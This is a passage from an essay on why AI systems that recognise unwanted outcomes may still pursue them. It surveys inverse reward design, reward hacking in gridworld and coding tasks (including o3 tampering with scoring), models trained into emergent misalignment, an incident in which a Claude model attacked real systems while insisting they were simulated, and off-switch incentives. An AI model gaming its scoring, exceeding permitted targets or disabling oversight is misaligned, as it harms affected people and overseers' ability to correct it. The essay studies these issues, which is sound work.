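In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) built something close to the evidence machine that switched from the dopamine drip to curing diseases. In their example, Alice, an engineer, expects her robot to cross only grass and dirt, so she writes a reward function that encourages it to reach its target quickly and stay off the grass. When the robot meets lava, which Alice never considered, the reward function gives it no reason to go around.

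The robot treats Alice's formula as evidence of what she wanted in the places she had in mind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to Grice's account of how listeners interpret speakers. In their model, each feature of the terrain has a weight, and the probability that *w* is the true set of weights is proportional to

*P*(*w*) × exp(*β* *w*·*φ*) / *Z*(*w*)

*P*(*w*) is the prior, and *φ* is how much of each feature the robot encounters when it follows Alice's formula in the training world. *β* is how good Alice is at designing rewards, and *Z*(*w*) adjusts for how well other formulas would have done there. The training world has no lava, so the weight on lava doesn't affect *φ* or *Z*. The robot therefore learns nothing about lava from Alice's formula and keeps the range of possibilities its prior allowed.

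Suppose crossing the lava could be worth −5, 0 or +5, and a detour over dirt is worth −2. Crossing is worth 0 on average, so a robot that maximised the average would cross. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot plan for the worst case instead, so it compares −5 with −2 and takes the detour.

A paperclip machine could be built to avoid situations its designers had not considered. If they had only imagined it bending wire, the formula they gave it would not be a reliable guide to the value of a world without people, so the machine would stay away from that world. It would also stay away from an unfamiliar cure, for the same reason. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their robot, which takes this approach, would avoid "a giant pot of gold", and they think it will need to ask its designer questions.

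The method also needs someone to choose a baseline for caution, because a worst case is only bad compared with something else. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that changing the baseline can change which action the robot chooses. If the baseline is the starting position, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is, which is sensible beside a lava field but not halfway through surgery. In their simulations, typical behaviour in the training world worked best as the baseline.

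The robot must also recognise when something is new. It avoided lava fairly well using raw sensor readings, even without a lava detector. It did worse when Alice's formula relied on a classifier that had already sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The robot then had to find weights on the raw readings that would explain the behaviour she wanted, and also work out how uncertain to be about those weights.

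### Preferences in the state of the world

Rohin Shah and colleagues proposed in 2019 that a robot could infer what people care about from the state of their surroundings, because people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves. For example, an unbroken vase in a busy hallway suggests that the people who live there have been walking round it.

Suppose a vase would survive a year in that hallway 90% of the time if the family cared about it and 10% of the time if they didn't. Finding it intact raises the odds that they care from even to nine to one. The robot can infer this without having met the family or watched them do anything. On a larger scale, the existence of hospitals, granaries and eight billion living people is strong evidence against the paperclip plan.

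The 10% figure requires knowing what would have happened to the vase if nobody had cared. A vase in a locked cupboard would survive either way, so the robot learns almost nothing from finding it intact. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the method also assumes people have already arranged things according to their preferences, which is a normative assumption. Malaria is part of the present state of the world, so a machine that didn't know how hard people have tried to get rid of it might conclude that they like it, or at least don't mind it.

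Turner and colleagues note that the method also assumes the correct reward is a weighted sum of features of the world, so someone has to supply a suitable list of features. Krakovna and colleagues expect that a robot using the starting state in this way would, like the sushi robot, interfere with changes that people want.

### Common sense from word vectors

None of these methods helps if the machine fails to foresee what its plan will do. In *Semantic Vector Spaces for Broadening Consideration of Consequences*, Summers Stay (2018) wanted machines to check their own actions for safety, as engineers check cars. He doubted that anyone could write down all the necessary common sense by hand. A database may record that gasoline causes a fire hazard but return nothing when someone asks what gasoline tends to do.

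He proposed using word vectors, lists of numbers that a program learns from a large body of text. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors, and adding and subtracting these vectors can solve analogies such as "life preserver is to boat as seat belt is to car." A system could also chain facts together to infer, for example, that a knife used on a cutting board could affect a finger on the board.

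The vectors were less useful for identifying which effects were bad. The nearest neighbours of "safe" included "unsafe", "dangerous" and "hazardous", because people use all these words in similar sentences. Summers Stay suggested correcting this with lists of synonyms and antonyms that people had compiled.

Summers Stay was clear that foresight isn't enough. When a boy hits a baseball through a window and his mother says "don't do that again", she could mean that he should never play near the house, or never move his arms. Summers Stay thought that understanding her takes a lifetime of experience and desires roughly like hers, though Williams's anthropologist might understand her without sharing those desires. He quoted Dario Amodei and colleagues' observation that "if everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it". A system that foresees every consequence of a cure and of a massacre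 still needs to know the user's goals to tell which to prevent.

Language models have since become a better source of common sense than word vectors, and can easily explain why a finger shouldn't be under a knife. They learned this from text in which people also say which consequences they object to.

### Language models in the gridworlds

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (June 2026), Çağatan and Zhao tested language models on gridworld games from a 2017 collection that also supplied some of the earlier side-effect tests. Several of the games have both their own reward and a hidden score that reflects what the designers wanted. The models saw the grid as text and the moves they could make, but the prompt didn't mention the goal, the scoring or safety.

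In the box game, an agent has to move a box out of its way and can push the box where it can never be retrieved. In the boat race, the agent is supposed to complete laps but earns points for crossing arrows in the right direction. In the supervisor game, the designers want the agent to avoid a shortcut, but the game only punishes the agent for taking it when a supervisor is present.

| Model | Box: reward / hidden score | Boat race: reward / hidden score | Supervisor: reward / hidden score |
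|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.4 / 28.5 | −19.0 / −14.0 | 14.8 / 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 41.2 / 34.8 | 9.4 / 12.7 | 28.1 / 13.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 42.4 / 34.1 | −19.9 / −9.1 | 22.5 / 5.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 32.3 / 22.8 | 24.1 / 48.4 | 25.8 / 12.3 |

The best possible scores are roughly 40 to 50. In the box game, every model's hidden score was between 6 and 10 points below its reward. All four models were trained on a great deal of text about people, but nothing on the grid suggests that anyone cares where the box ends up. A side-effect measure has an advantage here, because relative reachability would penalise making the box irretrievable whether or not the agent could identify a reason to avoid it. Çağatan and Zhao didn't add such a penalty, so we can't tell from their results how well it would work with a language model.

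These low hidden scores are weak evidence that the models were exploiting the reward, since nobody had told them what the reward was. Çağatan and Zhao checked this by telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in the boat race. Its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0, which suggests that missing information explained much of the low score. That was still well below the 48.4 that Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored without being told. GPT-5-mini often stepped back and forth over a single arrow and wrote in its reasoning that it was doing so.

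The training experiments are better evidence. Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller Qwen2.5 models to maximise the game's reward. At first, these models scored very badly on both measures. In the boat race, the two largest models reached a reward of about 22 while their hidden scores ended near 0. In the supervisor game, the largest reached about 40 with a hidden score of about 25, and prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed the same outcome. The models found a rewarding trick early and never tried the behaviour the designers wanted. These models are small by current standards, and the training runs for the largest stopped before they had fully settled.

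Qwen3-235B-Thinking achieved one of the best safety results by accident, in a game about accepting shutdown. Its hidden score was 41.3, close to the maximum, because it didn't avoid the square on which the game might switch it off. Its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the letter "I", which marks that square, for an item to collect. After the game shut it down, it wrote that the item "must have been picked up".

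## From recognising an unwanted outcome to avoiding it

A model that accepts shutdown because it has misread a letter does the right thing without recognising that it is right. A paperclip maximiser, by contrast, could foresee the disaster, recognise that the factory owner would hate it, and still carry on making paperclips.

### Bensinger's missing explanation

In 2013, Rob Bensinger of MIRI argued that a superintelligence could understand a wish without caring what the wisher meant by it. He imagined summoning one, wishing that it would fulfil his values, and ending up in a heap of ashes. The machine can't have been too stupid to understand the wish or too weak to grant it, because then it wouldn't be a superintelligence, and nobody built it to hate him. The disaster would be impossible if those were the only explanations, but indifference to what he meant could also explain it.

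The argument so far matches the example of the antiques dealer, who knows which letters the family would miss and steals them anyway. Bensinger adds an argument about timing. Programmers would build a simpler system, which he calls the seed, and the seed would improve itself until it became a superintelligence. The finished machine could explain human values better than any philosopher, but the programmers need that explanation before they write the seed's goals.

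Bensinger argues that telling the seed to replace its goals with human values, once it is clever enough to understand them, still requires somebody to code that instruction and a test for what counts as human values. If the test is flawed, like the rule to maximise the programmers' satisfaction, the superintelligence would know that the programmers would have preferred a better test but would have no reason to apply it.

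Bensinger's argument, though, depends on programmers writing the seed's goals before any machine can understand a sentence like "do what we would want". In practice, language models could discuss ethics sensibly before anyone had built a superintelligence, and Bensinger later acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected this so early.

### The dispute over GPT-4

In 2023, the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that this should make people at MIRI more optimistic. He granted that they had never expected a superintelligence to be ignorant of human values. But he thought they had expected it to be hard to write those values down in a form a machine could use, and that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had come close to doing it. Given a description of an outcome, GPT-4 could judge whether it was good about as reliably as an ordinary person could. He considered this more useful than understanding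 hidden inside a machine that might answer deceptively or not at all.

As an example of the older view, Barnett cited a 2017 talk in which Soares discussed the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse sets the broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, because its objective leaves out everything else Mickey cares about. Barnett didn't expect near-future AI systems to fail like the broom. He also said that GPT-4's answers didn't show that it cared about human values.

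Yudkowsky answered that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. The problem, in his view, is that nobody has a reliable way to get anything into a machine's preferences, and the complexity of human values makes the attempt more dangerous because the preferences have to contain more detail.

One reader suggested that the detail no longer had to go into the preferences, because a program could contain a very short instruction to ask GPT what is good. Another participant replied that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is also a short instruction, and it wouldn't make a superintelligence safe. The comparison is a little unfair, because a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the plan, whereas a machine could consult a language model at every step. But the instruction would still have to govern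 what the machine does. If a paperclip maximiser's objective function only counted paperclips, it would have no reason to follow a language model's advice about what is good, even if the advice was very good.

Soares thought Barnett was measuring the wrong skill. GPT-4 could work out that you should call an ambulance if Alice is in labour and your car has a flat tyre, but a superintelligence needs goals that stay good when it pursues them to extremes, and Soares didn't think people's answers to everyday dilemmas contain such goals. He guessed that designers should point the machine at the results of careful human reflection instead of trying to describe those results. Pointing it at a language model's imitation of that reflection would probably turn out much worse, because small errors in the imitation would compound. He also thought that choosing a good goal was less than a fifth of the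 whole problem, and that most of the rest was giving a machine any particular goal at all.

One reader asked how anyone knew that GPT-4 only predicted human preferences and didn't have them. If the claim that a model "doesn't care" means anything, it should imply something we can observe. Another participant thought that current models did care about people's preferences, but that it was unclear whether they still would once they were much more powerful and under more pressure. Both remarks suggest looking for cases where a model can tell that an action is unwanted and has some incentive to take it.

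### Whether judging something wrong has to move you

Some philosophers would object to Bensinger's story on conceptual grounds alone. Internalists hold that motivation is part of moral judgement, so anyone who sincerely judges an action wrong is at least somewhat motivated not to do it. Externalists hold that the judgement and the motivation are separate, and that most people have both because they also want to do what is right.

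Michael Smith, one of the philosophers who replied to McDowell about patterns, defended a moderate internalism in *The Moral Problem* (1994). On his view, someone who judges that she ought to do something is either motivated to do it or irrational, which allows for people too depressed to act on their principles. He argues that if you persuade a good person that she has been supporting the wrong political party, her motivation changes along with her judgement. Smith thinks an externalist can explain this only by saying she has a general desire to do whatever is right. He considers that desire a kind of fetish, since good people care directly about their friends and about justice. Externalists reply that a person can care about doing what is right and also care directly about friends and justice.

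Externalists' favourite example is the amoralist, who, as David Brink described him, recognises what morality requires and is indifferent to it. Internalists often reply, following R. M. Hare, that the amoralist uses "wrong" in inverted commas, to mean what other people call wrong. Smith compares the amoralist to a man blind from birth who has a device that lets him feel the surface properties of objects through his skin. The blind man can sort red objects from green ones, but people disagree about whether he is making judgements about colour.

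A paperclip maximiser would be a lot like the man with the device. If internalism is true and the machine has no motivation against its plan, then it has only predicted that people would call the plan wrong, without judging it wrong itself. But it would make the same predictions and the same paperclips whichever way we described it. So internalism can't reassure anyone who has heard a machine give the right answers, because they would have to find out whether it was motivated before they could call its answers moral judgements.

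The relevant judgement in the paperclip case, "The owner didn't mean this", may not be a moral one. It is a claim about what the owner intended. A burglar can know that the householder didn't mean to leave the window open, and hardly any internalist would say that this knowledge alone must give him some motivation to stay out.

### Studies of psychopaths

Whether any real person is an amoralist is partly a question for psychologists, and both sides have appealed to research on psychopaths, who show little empathy or remorse. In 1995, James Blair compared ten psychopaths with ten other patients in British secure hospitals. He asked them about moral offences, such as a child hitting another child, and about breaches of convention, such as talking in class. Most people say that talking would be fine if the teacher allowed it but hitting would still be wrong. Blair expected the psychopaths to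 say that both would be fine with the teacher's permission, but they said that both would still be wrong. They also mentioned the victim's welfare less often than the other patients did.

Internalists could take this as a sign that psychopaths don't fully grasp moral concepts, in which case they aren't amoralists. But Blair suspected that the men, who wanted to be released, were trying to show how well they had learned the rules. In 2012, Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl removed that incentive by telling 109 prisoners in advance that half of the acts on a list were morally wrong even without a rule against them, so calling everything wrong wouldn't help. The prisoners' overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well they sorted the acts, although some components of the scores did.

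In a 2010 study, Maaike Cima and colleagues found that psychopathic offenders judged moral dilemmas much as other people did. The researchers concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care. The study included only 14 psychopaths, too few to support such a broad conclusion with much confidence. A 2018 meta-analysis of many such studies found that people with more psychopathic traits do judge differently, but only slightly.

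No experiment of this sort can refute internalism, because an internalist can always reply that the prisoners used "wrong" to mean only what other people call wrong. Psychopathy is also a matter of degree, so these men may have had weak moral motivation rather than none. The more modest finding that is useful for the paperclip question is that people can sort acts much as others do while caring much less about the victims. This doesn't show that a mind could learn to sort acts this way without help from people, since psychopaths grew up among people who told them what was wrong.

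### Models that disown their own plans

Researchers can run better experiments on language models than on prisoners, because they can put the same model in the same situation repeatedly. One of the best-known results is in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) by METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI. METR gave models programming and research tasks with automatic scoring, and some models raised their scores by interfering with the scoring or finding the stored answer instead of doing the work. OpenAI's o3 did this in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks, but in every run of one research task.

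After o3 came up with one of these plans, METR asked it whether the plan was what the user intended. It answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its exploits were what the user intended. So o3 could recognise some of its violations, while others may have been misunderstandings.

A model's answer afterwards doesn't prove that it had considered the question when it acted. An agent that deletes a student's thesis might also say, if asked, that the student would mind. But inattention is a poor explanation here. When METR added instructions to one task telling o3 not to cheat, or to solve the task in the intended way, o3 still planned to cheat in most of its 20 attempts with each instruction. It planned to cheat in 14 of 20 attempts even when the prompt said that the work would help scientists and have real consequences. METR suggests a more innocent explanation,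 that models may see such tasks as games in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge. That might explain the exploits o3 defended, but it fits badly with the plan it disowned ten times.

*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) measures the gap more carefully. A model first judges a scenario as an outside observer and then faces a matching scenario as the agent. The researchers compare what it does with its own verdict, so a gap can't arise just because they and the model disagree about ethics. The paper concludes in its subtitle that post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, determines whether models act on their own moral judgement. Earlier work by the same project found that the models' broad grasp of morality forms before that stage, but that the decision to refuse a request draws on only a narrow part of it, concerned with harm. Such a model might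 understand that an act is a betrayal and still not refuse, because the betrayal doesn't look like harm.

Longer reasoning did not reduce cheating overall in the eight settings tested in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026). In one setting, a sales assistant can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. Every model cheated at least some of the time in most of the settings. Models cheated slightly more often when set to reason at length than when set to reason briefly, though the effect varied between settings, and two Claude models cheated at least as often with no reasoning at all. In four pairs of models, using reinforcement learning to train reasoning raised the rate of cheating by between 32% and 170%. Explicit bans helped much more than longer reasoning, and they nearly ended the cheating in the sales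 setting. The study did not test whether the models knew that their actions were unwanted, so it adds to METR's evidence about conduct but not to the evidence about knowledge.

### A model that explained the evidence away

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises. The instructions told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used login details that leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

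Throughout the incident, Mythos 5 kept writing that everything around it was simulated. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence the model had seen, without the surrounding context, to a fresh copy of the same model. The fresh copies judged 79% of the evidence to come from real systems, whereas the model had clearly labelled about 1% of it as real during the incident. The model could recognise signs that a system was real, but it hardly ever did while it had a task to finish.

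Anthropic also restarted the model from various points in the record with the text altered.

| Change to the record | What the model then did |
|---|---|
| Stronger hints that the internet was real | At one point, said the target might be real 88% of the time instead of about 11%, but took the risky action about as often (roughly 45%) |
| A line stating outright that the machine was live on the public internet | Never published the package by the original route, though it looked for a simulated alternative 22% of the time |
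| A reminder of the permitted targets, immediately before the next action | Stopped at once 90% of the time |
| The same reminder, three turns earlier | Stopped at once 40% of the time |

A real chance of harm didn't deter Mythos 5, but certain harm mostly did. Anthropic also found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, so this isn't a clear case of a model knowingly doing what its users would forbid. It still weakens the hope that recognising harm is enough to motivate a system to avoid it. The model's commitment to its task seems to have distorted its view of the facts, so a system may need some disposition to avoid harm before it will fairly assess whether it is causing any.

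Anthropic asked another model in the assessment, which it had built for internal research, whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. In 225 of 300 answers, the model said that it wouldn't. In 210 of those 225, it carried on anyway, usually after arguing that the targets were simulated or narrowing what it planned to do. Claude Opus 4.7 realised that it was attacking a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

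In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such an action only after saying that their surroundings were simulated. They were right this time, so it is hard to know how worrying the 30% is.

### Judgement in models trained to misbehave

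If recognising harm and avoiding it are separate, it should be possible to damage one without damaging the other. Researchers can try this using fine-tuning, which is extra training on a small set of examples. A model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, often starts to behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment.

Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average harmfulness of the models' worst answers rose from 0.07 to 0.71. The models' ratings of their own harmfulness and misalignment rose from close to zero to 0.62. A model that had lost the concept of harm, or had come to treat harm as good, would have had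 no reason to rate itself so badly. After further training on correct answers, the self-ratings fell to 0.14 but the harmfulness of the worst answers fell only to 0.43, so the retrained models rated themselves too favourably.

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found that this self-knowledge depends on the training material. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on six kinds of bad examples, then asked each version whether it was more like a well-behaved AI or a misaligned one. The versions trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice chose the misaligned one at least 96% of the time. The versions trained on insecure code or on bad legal or security advice chose the well-behaved one every time, although they also gave many harmful answers.

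When the insecure-code version saw one of its own answers next to a substitute, it correctly picked its own 97% of the time if the answer was harmless, but only 14% of the time if it was harmful. To misidentify mostly the harmful answers, it presumably had to tell them from harmless ones. When Weckauff and colleagues asked the models directly to rate how harmful answers were, the models rated harmful answers too mildly and harmless ones too severely. This could mean that the bad training had warped their judgement, or only that they tended to choose numbers near the middle of the scale.

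In another experiment, moral verdicts clearly did change. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) describes models fine-tuned to show narcissism, psychopathy or Machiavellianism. The researchers gave them dilemmas in which the harmful option both breaks moral rules and has worse consequences overall. The original models endorsed the harmful option 22.3% of the time, compared with an average of 44.3% for the fine-tuned models and 54.0% for the Machiavellian ones among them. The models may have been reporting what they would do more than what they thought was right, but they can't simply have kept their old opinions and ignored them.

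Models trained into misbehaving can be easy to correct, which suggests that they keep much of their earlier knowledge. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) made GPT-4o misbehave by training it on insecure code, then completely suppressed the misbehaviour with about 200 harmless examples. That is too few to teach a model ethics from scratch, so the retraining more likely returned the model to behaviour it already knew.

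### How designers try to supply the link

If knowing what people want doesn't guarantee acting on it, designers have to train or build the connection. OpenAI showed how much difference this makes in 2022 with InstructGPT, a set of versions of GPT-3 trained on responses that people had written or preferred. The original GPT-3 could only continue a text. Reviewers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of the original, which had 175 billion. The larger model must have absorbed at least as much about what people want, but OpenAI hadn't trained it to act on that knowledge.

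Later that year, Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, which uses what a model has already learned about values to shape its behaviour. The model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer against a written principle, and rewrites it. Anthropic then trains the model on the rewritten answers. Next, the model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, and those choices provide the reward for more training. This partly solves Bensinger's problem with the seed, because the model can already apply the word "harmful" well enough to grade its own answers, so the designers don't have to define it in code.

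But the grader can be wrong, and an answer that only looks principled earns the same reward as one that is. METR similarly warns that if developers penalise a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, they also train it to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

Another approach uses the objective function to link recognising an unwanted outcome to avoiding it. In an assistance game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, a person and a robot share a reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The robot therefore aims to get her what she wants, which it has to learn from her.

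A simple version involves an off-switch. Suppose a robot in the paperclip factory has a plan that it thinks has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the owner and a 40% chance of being worth −20. If it goes ahead, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it explains the plan and lets her decide, she will allow it only if it is good, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. In general, where *u* is the plan's value to her and E means the average over what the robot thinks possible,

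E[max(*u*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*u*], 0)

The robot does at least as well by leaving her in control of the switch, provided she knows what she wants and doesn't make mistakes.

The robot needs very little human morality to behave this way. Its only value is to serve her, and everything else can be a model that it improves over time. The weakness is that it defers because it is uncertain. Suppose it becomes certain that the plan is worth 10, and she wrongly presses the switch one time in ten. Deferring is then worth 9 and going ahead is worth 10, so it has a reason to disable the switch. That would be fine if the robot were right, but as Ryan Carey pointed out in 2018, a programming error could make it confidently wrong. It would then ignore her when she most needed to stop it.

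### How much of human values this requires

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, written when he was about to join Anthropic, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that a safe AI could have motives quite unlike ours. He is responding to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which predicts that current training methods will produce systems with a complex mix of strange drives, and that a superintelligence with such drives would take over and create a world worthless to people. Carlsmith thinks the strange drives are quite likely, and he accepts that an AI that reshaped the whole future to suit slightly wrong values would probably ruin it.

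Carlsmith denies that anyone has to build a machine with that kind of ambition. He would rather have machines that follow instructions and reject any option that involves seizing power or resisting shutdown. These motives apply to the machine's own actions, not to the state of the world. An agent that wanted to minimise the number of lies in the world might tell one lie to prevent five, whereas an agent with the honesty he has in mind checks whether the statement it is about to make would be a lie and, if so, doesn't make it.

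Carlsmith thinks motives of this sort can survive small errors, and he illustrates this with pictures of cats. A program with a slightly odd concept of a cat will still sort most photographs correctly. If you ask it for the most catlike image possible, it will search for whatever its concept rates highest, and the oddity may dominate the result. Similarly, a machine with a slightly odd concept of harm could still reject the paperclip plan, because killing everyone is far from a borderline case. The odd concept would matter much more if the machine were trying to build the least harmful universe it could.

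He lists several problems with his own proposal. People still want machines that pursue long-term results, such as making money over ten years, and any rule against certain actions gets in the way. A capable machine will tend to find the nearest route that the rule doesn't block. If it can't lie, it may take control by telling people carefully chosen truths. The designer also has to decide how much weight to give the rule, which is the problem of setting λ again. Other motives will override a rule with too little weight, as the task often overrode Mythos 5's reminder after only three turns. If the rule has too much weight, the machine may give too much importance to the tiny chance that a harmless remark counts as a lie.

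One reader of the essay doubted that training would make such rules a deep part of a machine's motivation. The reader argued that people keep to norms partly because they care about what sort of person they are, but developers mostly train AI systems to get results. The machine would therefore plan to get results, and the rules would only constrain that planning from outside. Another reader thought that the good behaviour of current models proves little, because a machine that cared only about reward would also behave well for as long as it couldn't escape control.

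Carlsmith's essay partly answers this. He thinks people who treat each misbehaving model as evidence of danger should also count the many times models behave well in situations their training didn't cover. He is also relying on machines of middling ability, which would have few chances to seize power and could help people work out how to make their successors safe. He calls it "extremely dangerous" to depend on such rules with a full superintelligence that has alien motives.
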